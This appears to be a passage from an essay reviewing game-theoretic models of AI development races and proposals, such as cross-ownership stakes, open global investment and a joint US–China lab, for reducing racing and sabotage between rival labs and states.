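Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that many later ones start from. Each team has an ability to build AI, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

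In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. They left out enmities above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can draw level by choosing s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the other team, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose before the other team would do better by trying to win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving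 the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4 and reduces the chance of disaster to 60%.

Lower enmity reduced the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that nations and groups could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

### What a mutual stake does to enmity

Cross-ownership could lower the part of enmity that comes from money. Suppose states A and B start with an enmity of 1. Of this, 0.4 is commercial, because the loser misses out on profits, and 0.6 is about security, because the loser fears what the winner could do with its AI.

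If each side owns 25% of the other's developer, the winner keeps 75% of the profits and the loser gets 25%. The commercial gap halves to 0.2, and the total falls from 1 to 0.8. Stakes of 50% remove the commercial gap and leave a total of 0.6. Stakes above 50% would lower the total further, but only by making each side earn more from losing than from winning.

These totals measure the gap between winning and losing. The model's formulas compare that gap with the gap between winning and disaster, which also shrinks because the winner gives away part of its profits. With 25% stakes, winning is worth 0.9 and losing 0.1, so losing is 89% as bad as a disaster. With 50% stakes, they are worth 0.8 and 0.2, so losing is 75% as bad.

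The table applies the formulas to two teams with μ set at 1.

| Stake each way | Gap between winning and losing | Enmity in the formulas | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's ability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.89 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |

Two rivals that could see each other's progress would therefore still face a 56% risk of disaster after exchanging half of their profits. If all of the enmity were commercial, the same exchange would remove it, and both sides would choose full safety. The effect of a stake depends mostly on how much of the enmity is about money and how much is about security, which nobody has measured for the United States and China.

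Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a different kind of sharing to the same model. Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, because the losers also value the donations to some extent. If the winner gives away half of the prize, and firms regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 62.5% of its previous level under the paper's formula.

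If no firm had yet taken a clear lead, a suitable clause could often produce full safety and leave every firm better off. Firms also had most reason to join when the race was most dangerous. Both findings are encouraging for cross-ownership, but Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided and that one part of it is as good as another. Profits fit that description much better than military power. Bova and colleagues also warn that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and so escape its promise to share the prize.

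### How much a small lead matters

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft from the research centre GovAI, makes the outcome partly random. A parameter, m, sets how much a lead raises a team's chance of winning. With two competitors, a team that is ahead by 0.1 wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 73% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the original model.

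A race can be decisive in this sense without giving the winner a decisive strategic advantage, since a small lead could guarantee victory in a contest for ordinary profits. A race that is close to a coin toss could also let the winner dominate everyone else.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the published version of the work, finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. A competitor gains more by cutting corners when a small lead is enough to win. The draft also found that enmity does more harm in decisive races, especially if the loser's unsafe AI can also cause a disaster. A stake that lowers enmity should therefore be most useful in decisive races.

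Shares might also give each side a better view of the other's progress, but the models disagree about whether that helps. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when nobody knew anyone's ability. Emery and colleagues found that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are level. In one of their examples, letting everyone see both abilities was safer than letting each side see only its own, provided m was below about 6. Published accounts could therefore reduce the danger when one side is far ahead and increase it when the two are close.

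In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous actions, and risk attitudes alone did not explain the results. Shares in the leader would give a laggard some payoff even if it lost, which might make it less likely to choose unsafe development.

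In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

### Paying a laggard to stop

Stakes pay money, and *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) compares money with knowledge as a way to keep a laggard out of the race. In its model, two states accumulate discoveries over many periods. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner in every later period and harms the loser. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

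The leader can offer the laggard a deal. The laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. If either side breaks the deal, the race starts again.

When ordinary AI advances are very profitable, this works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states accept when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the leader is three or more ahead, it prefers to keep its discoveries because the laggard isn't enough of a threat.

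Alternatively, the leader can pay the laggard to stay out of the race. The gap then widens with each discovery until the laggard would not re-enter even if the payments ended, at which point the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this, so it plans to start racing shortly beforehand. The leader foresees that too, so it plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the deal never starts.

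Dividends from a stake would face the same problem if they were the laggard's only reason to hold back. The leader pays because the laggard could race again, but the laggard loses that ability by holding back. Payments are most likely to collapse when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far off. Stafford and Trager did find some cases in which payments work and sharing knowledge does not.

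Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Some scholars doubt that the treaty was really an exchange of this kind. Some studies also suggest that states which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. A leader that shares AI knowledge would run a similar risk, while the main risk of sharing only profits would be what the laggard buys with them.

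### Three labs and a contested prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the hurry in an AI race comes from the prize. The model follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If it slows down, safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

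Each surviving lab is worth a fixed amount, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. If all three labs survive, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Gan measures danger as an accumulated hazard, which is 1.39 at full speed, equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083. If the labs chose a common speed to maximise their joint value, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Of the 0.083, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest comes from impatience and from each lab counting only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

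| Case | Computing power spent on research | Time to the final stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize is 75% of total value | 95% | 15 months | 81.4% |
| Prize is 50% (Gan's starting case) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize is 25% | 8.4% | 29 months | 48.7% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs choose a common speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Cutting the prize's share of payoffs from 0.50 to 0.25 lowers the racing threshold from 0.083 to 0.045. Research falls by more than four fifths, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 26 percentage points.

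Gan's payoffs don't include cross-ownership, but a mutual stake would have a similar effect. Suppose each lab gave each of its two rivals a sixth of any prize it won. The winner would keep two thirds and each loser would get a sixth, so the winner would get half the prize more than each loser. In Gan's equations, this weakens the contest as much as cutting the prize's share to 0.25 does, apart from a small effect on how the labs discount later income. If each lab gave each rival a third, winning would bring no extra money, and the labs would slow almost to a standstill.

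A stake held by only one lab would do much less. Even when Gan made one lab cut its research to the common-speed level, its rivals slowed only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe fell to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for all three labs would achieve.

The direction of the results matters more than the exact percentages, because most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that the prize was half of total value and that racing labs use half of their computing power for research, then made the contest sensitive enough to a lead that labs would behave this way. Cutting the prize leaves that sensitivity unchanged. This is the right comparison for a stake, because shares would change what a lab wins but not how much a month's lead helps it.

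The prize also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common speed, down from 91% in the starting case. If each lab counted all the danger it created, removing the contest would close 20% of that gap, down from 39%.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also found that danger can make competitors hold back. They modelled two firms whose AI becomes hazardous when it runs ahead of safety research. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium in the main version of the model. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or pace themselves, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think this might apply to competition between the United States and China.

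Each firm's income in their model rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Suppose one step of progress raises a firm's income by 30% and lowers its rival's by 20%. If the firms are level and each owns 20% of the other, the same step raises the first firm's income by only 20%. The stake makes getting ahead less profitable, but a step that both firms take together still raises each firm's income by about 10%.

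### When the competitors are states

The labs in Gan's model cannot attack each other, and none fears conquest if it comes second. Two models from RAND, an American research organisation, describe states instead of labs.

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The first to succeed receives P₁ and the other receives a smaller amount, P₂. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

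(0.5 − x)(P₁ − P₂) > c

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. This is worth 16 and costs 10, so both countries accelerate, although each would be 10 better off if neither did.

If the whole gap of 80 is money and each country holds a 25% stake in the other's AI, the gap falls to 40. Accelerating alone is then worth only 8, which is less than the cost. If half of the gap is about security, the same stakes reduce it only to 60, and accelerating alone is worth 12, which is more than the cost. The countries would then need stakes above 37.5% to escape the dilemma. If 60 of the 80 is about security, even 50% stakes are not enough.

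The two countries could still race after escaping the dilemma. Each would prefer the normal pace if it expected the other to choose it too, but would accelerate if it expected the other to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that each side needs a way to verify what the other is doing.

*Against racing to AGI* disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits, that haste increases several dangers, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. In RAND's terms, this means a smaller gap between first and second place and a larger c. If that is right, a country has reason to slow down even without a stake in its rival, and the difficulty is persuading governments of this.

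Root (2026) is less hopeful in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model's first version, the United States and China each make a single choice. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then added "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition made the situation less stable.

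Repeated play adds to the incentive to compete in Root's model, but it can support restraint in the model of Abraham and colleagues. Their two countries keep earning income from ordinary AI progress until one of them develops AGI. If they earn more in the meantime at the normal pace than by racing, and AGI is probably a long way off, neither wants to start a race. A stake that paid dividends from today's AI products could help sustain restraint in their model, but it would do less in Root's.

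Gan and Root reach such different results mainly because the competitors in their models have different options and different things to lose. In Gan's model, a lab can only speed up or slow down, and it loses only the commercial prize by coming second, so sharing that prize removes most of its reason to hurry. A state in Root's model can damage its rival's project and may face new weapons if it doesn't. As in Grieco's formula, the more the state fears its rival's new power, the larger the stake it would need to leave the project alone.

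Both models suggest that a shared danger encourages restraint. In Gan's model, labs want to slow down together because a catastrophe at one ruins the others. Root found that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model included accumulating risks such as misuse, proliferation and AI that its makers cannot control. A government that takes these dangers seriously has reason to hold back even if it owns no shares, and dividends would add to that reason. Dividends would do much less to restrain a government that worries only about its rival's weapons.

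### Competitors that already own shares in each other

Some American technology companies own large stakes in their competitors. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat, according to legal filings that the New York Times reported in March 2025. Amazon had agreed by late 2024 to invest $8 billion in Anthropic. Later investments and Anthropic's IPO will have changed the percentages.

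Companies that own stakes in rivals have kept competing with them. Abraham and colleagues report that in 2025, when Google already owned part of Anthropic, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. The agreement that settled Microsoft's 27% stake also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI. Amazon trains its own models. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were among six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it doesn't address how fast they develop AI.

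Stakes this small and one-sided give a company little reason to slow down. Suppose Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had equal chances of winning Gan's contest, and Google could raise its own chance by two percentage points by taking one from each rival. If Google owned 14% of Anthropic, it would bear 14% of Anthropic's one-point loss, so its gain would fall from 2 points' worth of the prize to 1.86, or by 7%. The stake would give Anthropic, which owns no comparable part of Google, no reason to slow down.

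The American holdings are therefore poor evidence against large mutual stakes, which nobody has tried. But they show that a company can own a valuable part of a competitor and still try to beat it, and a state might do the same.

They are even less informative about sabotage. If Google damaged Anthropic's data centres, American courts could punish the people responsible and make Google pay, so Google has ample reason not to attack them whether or not it owns shares in Anthropic. No court has comparable power over China and the United States, so a stake would have to provide some of the deterrence that courts provide between companies.

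## 2024–2025: proposals to give rival powers a share in advanced AI

Google and Microsoft bought stakes in their competitors for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2024 and 2025, several writers proposed that governments deliberately create similar ties, by letting China share in American AI or by having the two countries own a laboratory together. The proposals differ mainly in what the rival would get, which ranges from little more than money to the AI itself.

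### Open global investment

Bostrom's open global investment model starts from the present situation, in which private companies build the most advanced AI and investors from many countries own shares in them. He would widen that ownership instead of handing development to a government. He holds this view tentatively and presents the model mainly so that people can compare it with other plans.

In the fullest version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", leads development. Anyone in the world can buy shares, and state investment funds buy large blocks. Strategic rivals may invest too, up to a limit of perhaps 20% per country. The US government promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. In another version, several companies compete, much as they do now. Either version would require a change in American policy, because a government committee can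 currently block foreign investors from buying even a significant minority stake in a sensitive company.

A rival could own a large stake in an AI company but have few of the votes. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Everyone might be able to buy the first class, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two. If 90% of the shares carry 1 vote, 9% carry 10 and 1% carry 1,000, and all of them earn the same dividend, a rival that owns 20% of the company, all in the lowest class, has 1.7% of the votes, while the owners of the top class have 85%.

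Bostrom argues that investment would give rivals an alternative to resentment and open hostility, and might make them less willing to join a risky race. The argument applies to individuals as well as states. If powerful people in China owned shares, they would have personal reasons to oppose an attack on the company, whatever the government thought about the balance of power. (A government planning a secret attack could keep them out of the discussion, though.)

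The single-company version also includes measures that would make a rival more nervous. Cooperating governments would help AGI Corp finish first with a big lead, for instance by subsidising it and denying advanced chips to its competitors. The United States could still restrict chip exports to its geopolitical rivals, and could offer the shares with the most votes to countries that joined in. A Chinese fund might own a fifth of a company whose lead depended partly on keeping chips out of China. A bigger lead would make the fund's shares more valuable but also give the Chinese government more to fear.

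### How much of the profit would a 20% holder get?

If state A owns 20% of a developer in state B, and B's citizens own the rest, A wants the developer to succeed only if k, the weight A puts on B's lead, is below one third. Open global investment changes that calculation in two opposing ways.

Worldwide ownership helps because investors in third countries would receive some of the profits that would otherwise go to B. Taxes have the opposite effect. Bostrom notes that a company pays them mainly to the country where it is incorporated, which gives other countries a reason to prefer a project that several governments own jointly.

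If a is A's share of the pre-tax profits and b is B's share, including the tax, then A wants success under Grieco's formula when k is below a/(b − a). The table uses an invented tax rate of 25%.

| Who owns the other 80% | Tax | A receives | B receives | A wants success if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's citizens | None | 20% | 80% | 0.33 |
| B's citizens | 25% | 15% | 85% | 0.21 |
| Half B's citizens, half third countries | None | 20% | 40% | 1 |
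| Half B's citizens, half third countries | 25% | 15% | 55% | 0.38 |

Spreading the shares around the world triples the k at which a 20% stake is enough, but the tax cancels most of that increase. If B exempted A's shares from the tax, the limit in the last row would rise to 0.67. Bostrom accepts that the United States could offer such a concession but thinks other countries would be more likely to get one from an intergovernmental project.

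So the 20% ceiling is less of a problem than it first looks, as long as A sees the other foreign shareholders as neutral. If most of them were B's allies, A might count their profits as part of B's lead. Like the original threshold, the table covers only money.

### Investing and racing at the same time

Bostrom acknowledges a larger problem, which is that AGI could help armed forces with planning and logistics, drones, weapons research and cyber operations even if nobody had designed it for war. The host government might therefore restrict foreign sales of its best systems. A rival that expected this might build its own AI even if it had invested heavily in American companies and was reasonably confident that the United States would respect its property.

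That last condition makes this problem different from the commitment problem, in which A doubts that B will keep paying. Here A expects to get its dividends but still builds its own AI, because it can't use them to buy a system that B refuses to sell. Bostrom concludes that the participation on offer is at present "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

Bostrom also raises a less military concern about relative position. Many people and governments have positional preferences, which depend on how much others have, so more wealth for everyone does not satisfy them. Ordinary wants are easier to meet. If AI brought almost unlimited wealth, a tiny share of it might satisfy them all, and someone who owned ten solar systems would hardly need the thousand galaxies that somebody else had.

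A larger windfall can make positional preferences more important. Suppose A values its first $1 trillion of dividends in full, places no value on any beyond that, and counts each dollar of B's lead as a loss of 25 cents. A owns 20% of the developer, and B's citizens own the rest. If the developer earns $2 trillion, A gains $400 billion and deducts $300 billion for B's lead, so it wants the developer to succeed. If the developer earns $10 trillion, A receives five times as much, but it values that $2 trillion at only $1 trillion and deducts $1.5 trillion for B's lead, so it prefers that the developer fail.

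Bostrom replies to the objection mostly by comparing the model with its realistic alternatives. If the United States nationalised AI development, as it did with the atomic bomb, or left it to closely held private companies, rivals would have even more reason to build their own AI because they would be less likely to share in the proceeds. That seems right, but it only shows that a stake is better than none. It doesn't help much in choosing between open investment and an arms-control agreement, though Bostrom suggests the two could be combined.

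A stake might also lead rivals to move a little more slowly or run smaller projects. Most of the race models support this.

Bostrom's most ambitious claim is that even great powers might slow down unilaterally and rely on the shared project if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extremely high risk of human extinction. In his view, the prospect of profit from their shares could be enough to persuade them.

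In an invented example, power A values its own victory at 100 and a disaster at 0. It values rival B's victory at 20 without a stake in B's AI and at 40 with one. If A races, each side is equally likely to win, provided there is no disaster. If A steps back, the risk of disaster is 10%, and B wins if disaster is avoided. Without a stake, stepping back is worth 18 to A, so A steps back once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds 70%. With a stake, stepping back is worth 36, and the threshold falls to 49%. The stake therefore changes A's decision only if A thinks the risk from racing is between 49% and 70%.

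The limits depend on the invented values, but the general point holds for other values too. Dividends can deter a government from racing if it fears the technology too little to stop on its own, but not if it has no fear at all. A government that thinks the technology is fairly safe will probably keep racing.

### A single project, and the Intelsat precedent

If there had to be only one AGI project in the world, Bostrom thinks China might be more willing to close its own in favour of an intergovernmental project than an American company, even with an equal stake in that company. He adds that a very large American lead might change this, because further competition would clearly be futile and would only leave less time for safety work. But a rival that far behind might also be more tempted by sabotage.

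Bostrom compares open investment with Intelsat, a Washington-based consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite communications network. Member countries owned shares, earned a return on them, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the system. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries still developed a rival network, Intersputnik. The example is discouraging for AI because they did so even though communications satellites threatened nobody's survival. Bostrom argues that neither the Intelsat model nor open investment would prevent competing projects without additional measures.

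Bostrom also intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which the world might need different arrangements. The fear of a decisive strategic advantage is largely about that later period. China would have to decide whether to rely on its shares before anyone knew what they would entitle it to once superintelligence arrived.

### Criticisms that concern power

*Open global investment comparisons and criticisms* (2025) sorts the objections to Bostrom's model into claims that it won't work, won't do enough, or will have bad side effects. Several objections from readers on LessWrong, a forum that republished the paper in August 2025, relate to relative power.

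One reader thought Bostrom had misidentified the problem. The model spreads the benefits and influence AI brings, but the reader's deepest worry was that AI would let one actor accumulate power that nobody could check. A company with such power could also block any later reform of the arrangement. The worry resembles the version of the relative-gains objection that compensation doesn't answer.

Another reader asked what would stop a company from trying to take over the world with its AI. Bostrom answered that the model gives two parties a chance to stop a dangerous system, since the company can decline to build it and the host government can forbid it, whereas a government project would have only one. But both parties are in the same country, so they might protect China from a reckless American company, but not from an American company and government that agreed.

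A third reader doubted that foreign governments would believe any American guarantee under President Trump. Bostrom pointed out that international investors still want American assets. The reader replied that investors can buy American assets without trusting the American government, and that Trump sees the world almost entirely in zero-sum terms. If a president did see it that way, he would not want China to have a fifth of the profits, even if foreign governments believed the guarantee.

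Readers also asked whether the model could work for companies based in China, where property rights are weaker and the Communist Party has more influence over business. Bostrom thought this made a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. The problem is more serious for cross-ownership, because both sides need shares that are worth holding. If Americans could not rely on shares in a Chinese developer, only China would have a financial reason for restraint.

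Another proposal would have foreign governments buy only existing shares of listed companies. The company would receive no new cash, so the buyer would not be paying to speed up its rival's project. Very large purchases could still push up the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A year before Bostrom's paper, Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) looked at the same problem from the US government's position. Earlier writing on international benefit-sharing was mostly about global welfare and inequality, but Justen asked what the United States might get in return. The government could offer benefits to persuade other countries to join a coalition for safe AI, or to secure a lead that would give American developers time to work on safety.

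Justen divides offers into benefit-sharing and power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives the other country something valuable without much changing the balance of power between it and the provider, while power-sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the provider. The table sorts some of the essay's examples into these two kinds. The weights mentioned there are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

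| | Benefit-sharing | Power-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Aid, perhaps set as a percentage of the profits in an AI index | Very lucrative payments that the provider cannot take back |
| AI systems | Monitored access, or models one to three generations old | Weights of the most advanced models |
| Defence | Cybersecurity help, early warning systems | Offensive military technology |
| Decisions | Invitations to ethics groups and safety research | A veto over developing or releasing a model |

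A small stake with few votes falls in the first column, so by definition it leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged and can't satisfy a state that objects to that balance. A stake large enough to change the balance would be power-sharing, and the host would have its own relative-gains reason to refuse it.

Justen reaches a similar conclusion about China. If the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, offering it benefits might not be enough. China could worry that the United States would break the agreement and keep sole control of the technology, and if tensions were high, China might attack American data centres first. Justen thinks power-sharing should be an option for this reason and because it might prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

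Justen says the line between the two columns is blurred, and military examples make it harder to draw. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to hit the other, so Justen lists the sharing of missile defences among the things that could upset it, even though better defences cannot attack anyone.

Offers of either kind can also backfire. Governments that expect the United States to pay them for slowing down have a reason to speed up first, to gain bargaining power. Technology that the United States shares for peaceful purposes may spread, as may have happened with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

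The essay lists several ways to make promises more believable, including phased agreements. China might halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its promises. This would protect China only while the programme was still worth restarting, and the programme would lose value with each new American model.

Justen admits that all of these methods might fail to bind a country with a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments expecting this may refuse agreements that everyone would otherwise want. Justen calls the problem formidable and doesn't try to solve it.

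Countries can also share the benefits of AI to compete with a rival rather than to reassure it. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists strengthening partnerships and securing market share relative to China among the geopolitical motives for sharing. Supplying other countries with cheap American AI would widen the American lead that worries China.

### A joint US–China laboratory

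Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, proposed sharing the AI itself. They argued for cooperation after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025. The model matched some of OpenAI's recent models, and its release led many Americans to call for a faster race.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite lesson. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. It may make sense for a runner with a head start of nine and a half miles to race, but two runners who start level would do better to call it off if they can.

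Suppose losing the race is ten times as bad as winning is good, and calling it off is worth zero. Racing is then worthwhile only for a rival with more than about a 91% chance of winning. Two evenly matched rivals each have a 50% chance, so racing is worthwhile for neither.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI lead may become more valuable as it grows. For example, a 5% advantage might bring 5% more of the world's output, and a 10% advantage 20% more. They answer that this gives a leader reason to extend its lead, but that evenly matched competitors have little to gain from the first few steps, particularly since each can match the other.

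Emery, Park and Trager's finding that evenly matched rivals cut corners doesn't contradict this, because it applies to rivals without an agreement. A deal is most valuable when rivals are nearly equal, which is also when restraint is hardest to maintain without one.

The March essay suggested a company with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would control it equally and split its profits equally through taxation. Seven weeks later, Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) described a merger of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, under a name like "OpenSeek". The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.

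These proposals favor sharing AI over disarmament because AI has many civilian uses. Giving up missiles frees money for hospitals, whereas giving up AI also means losing new medicines and economic growth. AI is also easier to share than most weapons. One country's use of a model takes nothing away from another's, and copying it costs almost nothing, so a lagging country can catch up at once if the leader hands over its model.

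Each running copy of a model occupies chips, so a country with one ten-thousandth of its rival's computing power could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to split their inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) roughly equally.

### What happens to the gap

The joint lab is meant to address the relative-gains objection by preventing B's lead, rather than by compensating A for it as a 20% stake does. If A and B receive equal profits and equally powerful AI, A has no gap to object to, however large its k.

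The division need not be perfect. Suppose the lab earns $2 trillion and A's k is 1. With half of the profits, A would want the lab to succeed even if B gained a military and political edge that A valued at up to $1 trillion. With a 20% stake, A would object even if B gained no such edge.

However, equal shares could give B a new objection. Suppose B has 75 units of inference compute and A has 25. An equal split would give each 50, and B would lose its three-to-one advantage. Grieco's standard for a balanced deal would instead keep the division of compute roughly as it was. An equal split takes less from the leader when the two countries start closer together, which is another reason a joint lab suits evenly matched competitors better than unequal ones.

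Giving two countries the same model also wouldn't make them equally powerful. One might have more factories to build the drones the model designed, or an army quicker to adopt them. Goldstein and Salib expect simultaneous access to preserve today's balance of power, which is plausible as a rough guess but not guaranteed.

A country that holds a copy of the model is somewhat better protected against broken promises than a shareholder. If the United States left the joint lab, China would keep the latest model, although it would lose access to the next one. Bostrom recounts how Britain was left without such protection after the Second World War. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 the United States cut its allies off from the technology they had helped to develop, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense.

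### Could the joint lab stay ahead?

The arrangement fails if either country has a better model elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib reject a simple promise to share because a government could develop its best model in secret and hand over an inferior one. They would instead make the joint lab the best in the world. It would offer the highest pay and the most computing power, and both governments would direct their AI investment into it.

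A small suspicion that B has a better secret model could undermine the arrangement. If the same lab has profits of $2 trillion and a k of 1, and such a model would give B power that A values at $20 trillion, A wants the lab to succeed only if A thinks the chance that B has one is below 5%. Researchers from both countries would also take home what they learned, so a secret project would start at the frontier and only have to improve on it.

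Goldstein and Salib think the necessary transparency is achievable because the most powerful systems will probably need huge, conspicuous computing facilities. Each country only has to be confident that the other has nothing better than the lab's models, so it doesn't have to inspect every smaller project. This approach works less well if a new algorithm gives a modest computing cluster a large advantage.

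Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia verified limits on each other's nuclear weapons, but inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib cite this as a reason to reduce tensions over other disputes, such as Taiwan. The breakdown also suggests that transparency may disappear in a crisis, when rivals would need it most.

Bostrom is more doubtful about joint projects. An international AGI lab would not remove the incentive to run national ones, and he doubts that any currently feasible version would be big enough to take a commanding lead. Governments might have to ban all competing projects, which he thinks they are unlikely to agree to. If they did agree, they might be able to impose the same ban alongside a jointly owned company instead.

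The competing project wouldn't have to be secret. If Google or Anthropic overtook the joint lab, the United States would have the better model even if its government had kept its promises. Goldstein and Salib's plan therefore requires the American government to hold back, absorb or outspend some of the country's most valuable companies.

Bostrom also worries that staff from many countries would make it hard to stop people stealing models before they were safe to release. Goldstein and Salib see leaks between Americans and Chinese as a benefit, because they keep the two countries level. Leaks to anyone else would still be dangerous, and a larger international staff would give thieves more opportunities.

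Official talks have been much less ambitious than any of these plans. A meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024 stalled. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments moved towards a new dialogue on AI risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised them to limit it to a modest exchange of technical practice and to leave export controls and access to American models off the agenda. A joint lab would require agreement on both of those issues.

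## 2025–2026: whether governments expect AI to be decisive

To deter sabotage or racing, a stake has to outweigh a government's fear of what its rival could do with advanced AI, which depends on how decisive the government expects AI to be. A government that expects AI to make the leading country richer, as electricity did, might leave a rival's project alone for a modest share of the profits. But one that expects the first superintelligence to decide the contest permanently would probably give up almost any share to stop its rival from building it first. Strategists disagree about which forecast is right and whether Washington or Beijing believes the second one strongly enough to act on it.

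### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the others through AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Like the neorealists, they assume that states try to preserve their relative power. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither could survive the retaliation.

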